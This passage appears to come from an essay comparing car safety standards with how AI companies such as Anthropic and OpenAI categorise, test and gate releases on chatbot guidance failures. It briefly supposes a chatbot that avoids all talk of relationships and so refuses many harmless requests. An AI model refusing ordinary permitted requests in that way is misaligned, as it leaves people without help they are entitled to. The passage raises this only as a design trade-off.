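Language-model developers also have no agreed vocabulary like the one carmakers use to describe an ODD. Anthropic sorts requests for guidance into nine domains of life, while OpenAI tracks categories such as emotional reliance and mental health. A lonely person asking whether to leave a partner could fall under "relationships" at one company and "emotional reliance" at the other. Because the companies use different categories and different graders, their failure rates can't be compared. Chatbots are also harder to restrict than cars. A car can stay off unlit roads, but a chatbot that avoided all talk of relationships would refuse many harmless requests.

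No counterpart to ISO 21448 is in general use for language models. Each company decides which clusters of failures to test for, what results would block a release, and how much of this to publish. OpenAI, for example, set its own rule that personality problems can stop a launch, and it could change that rule without anyone else's approval.
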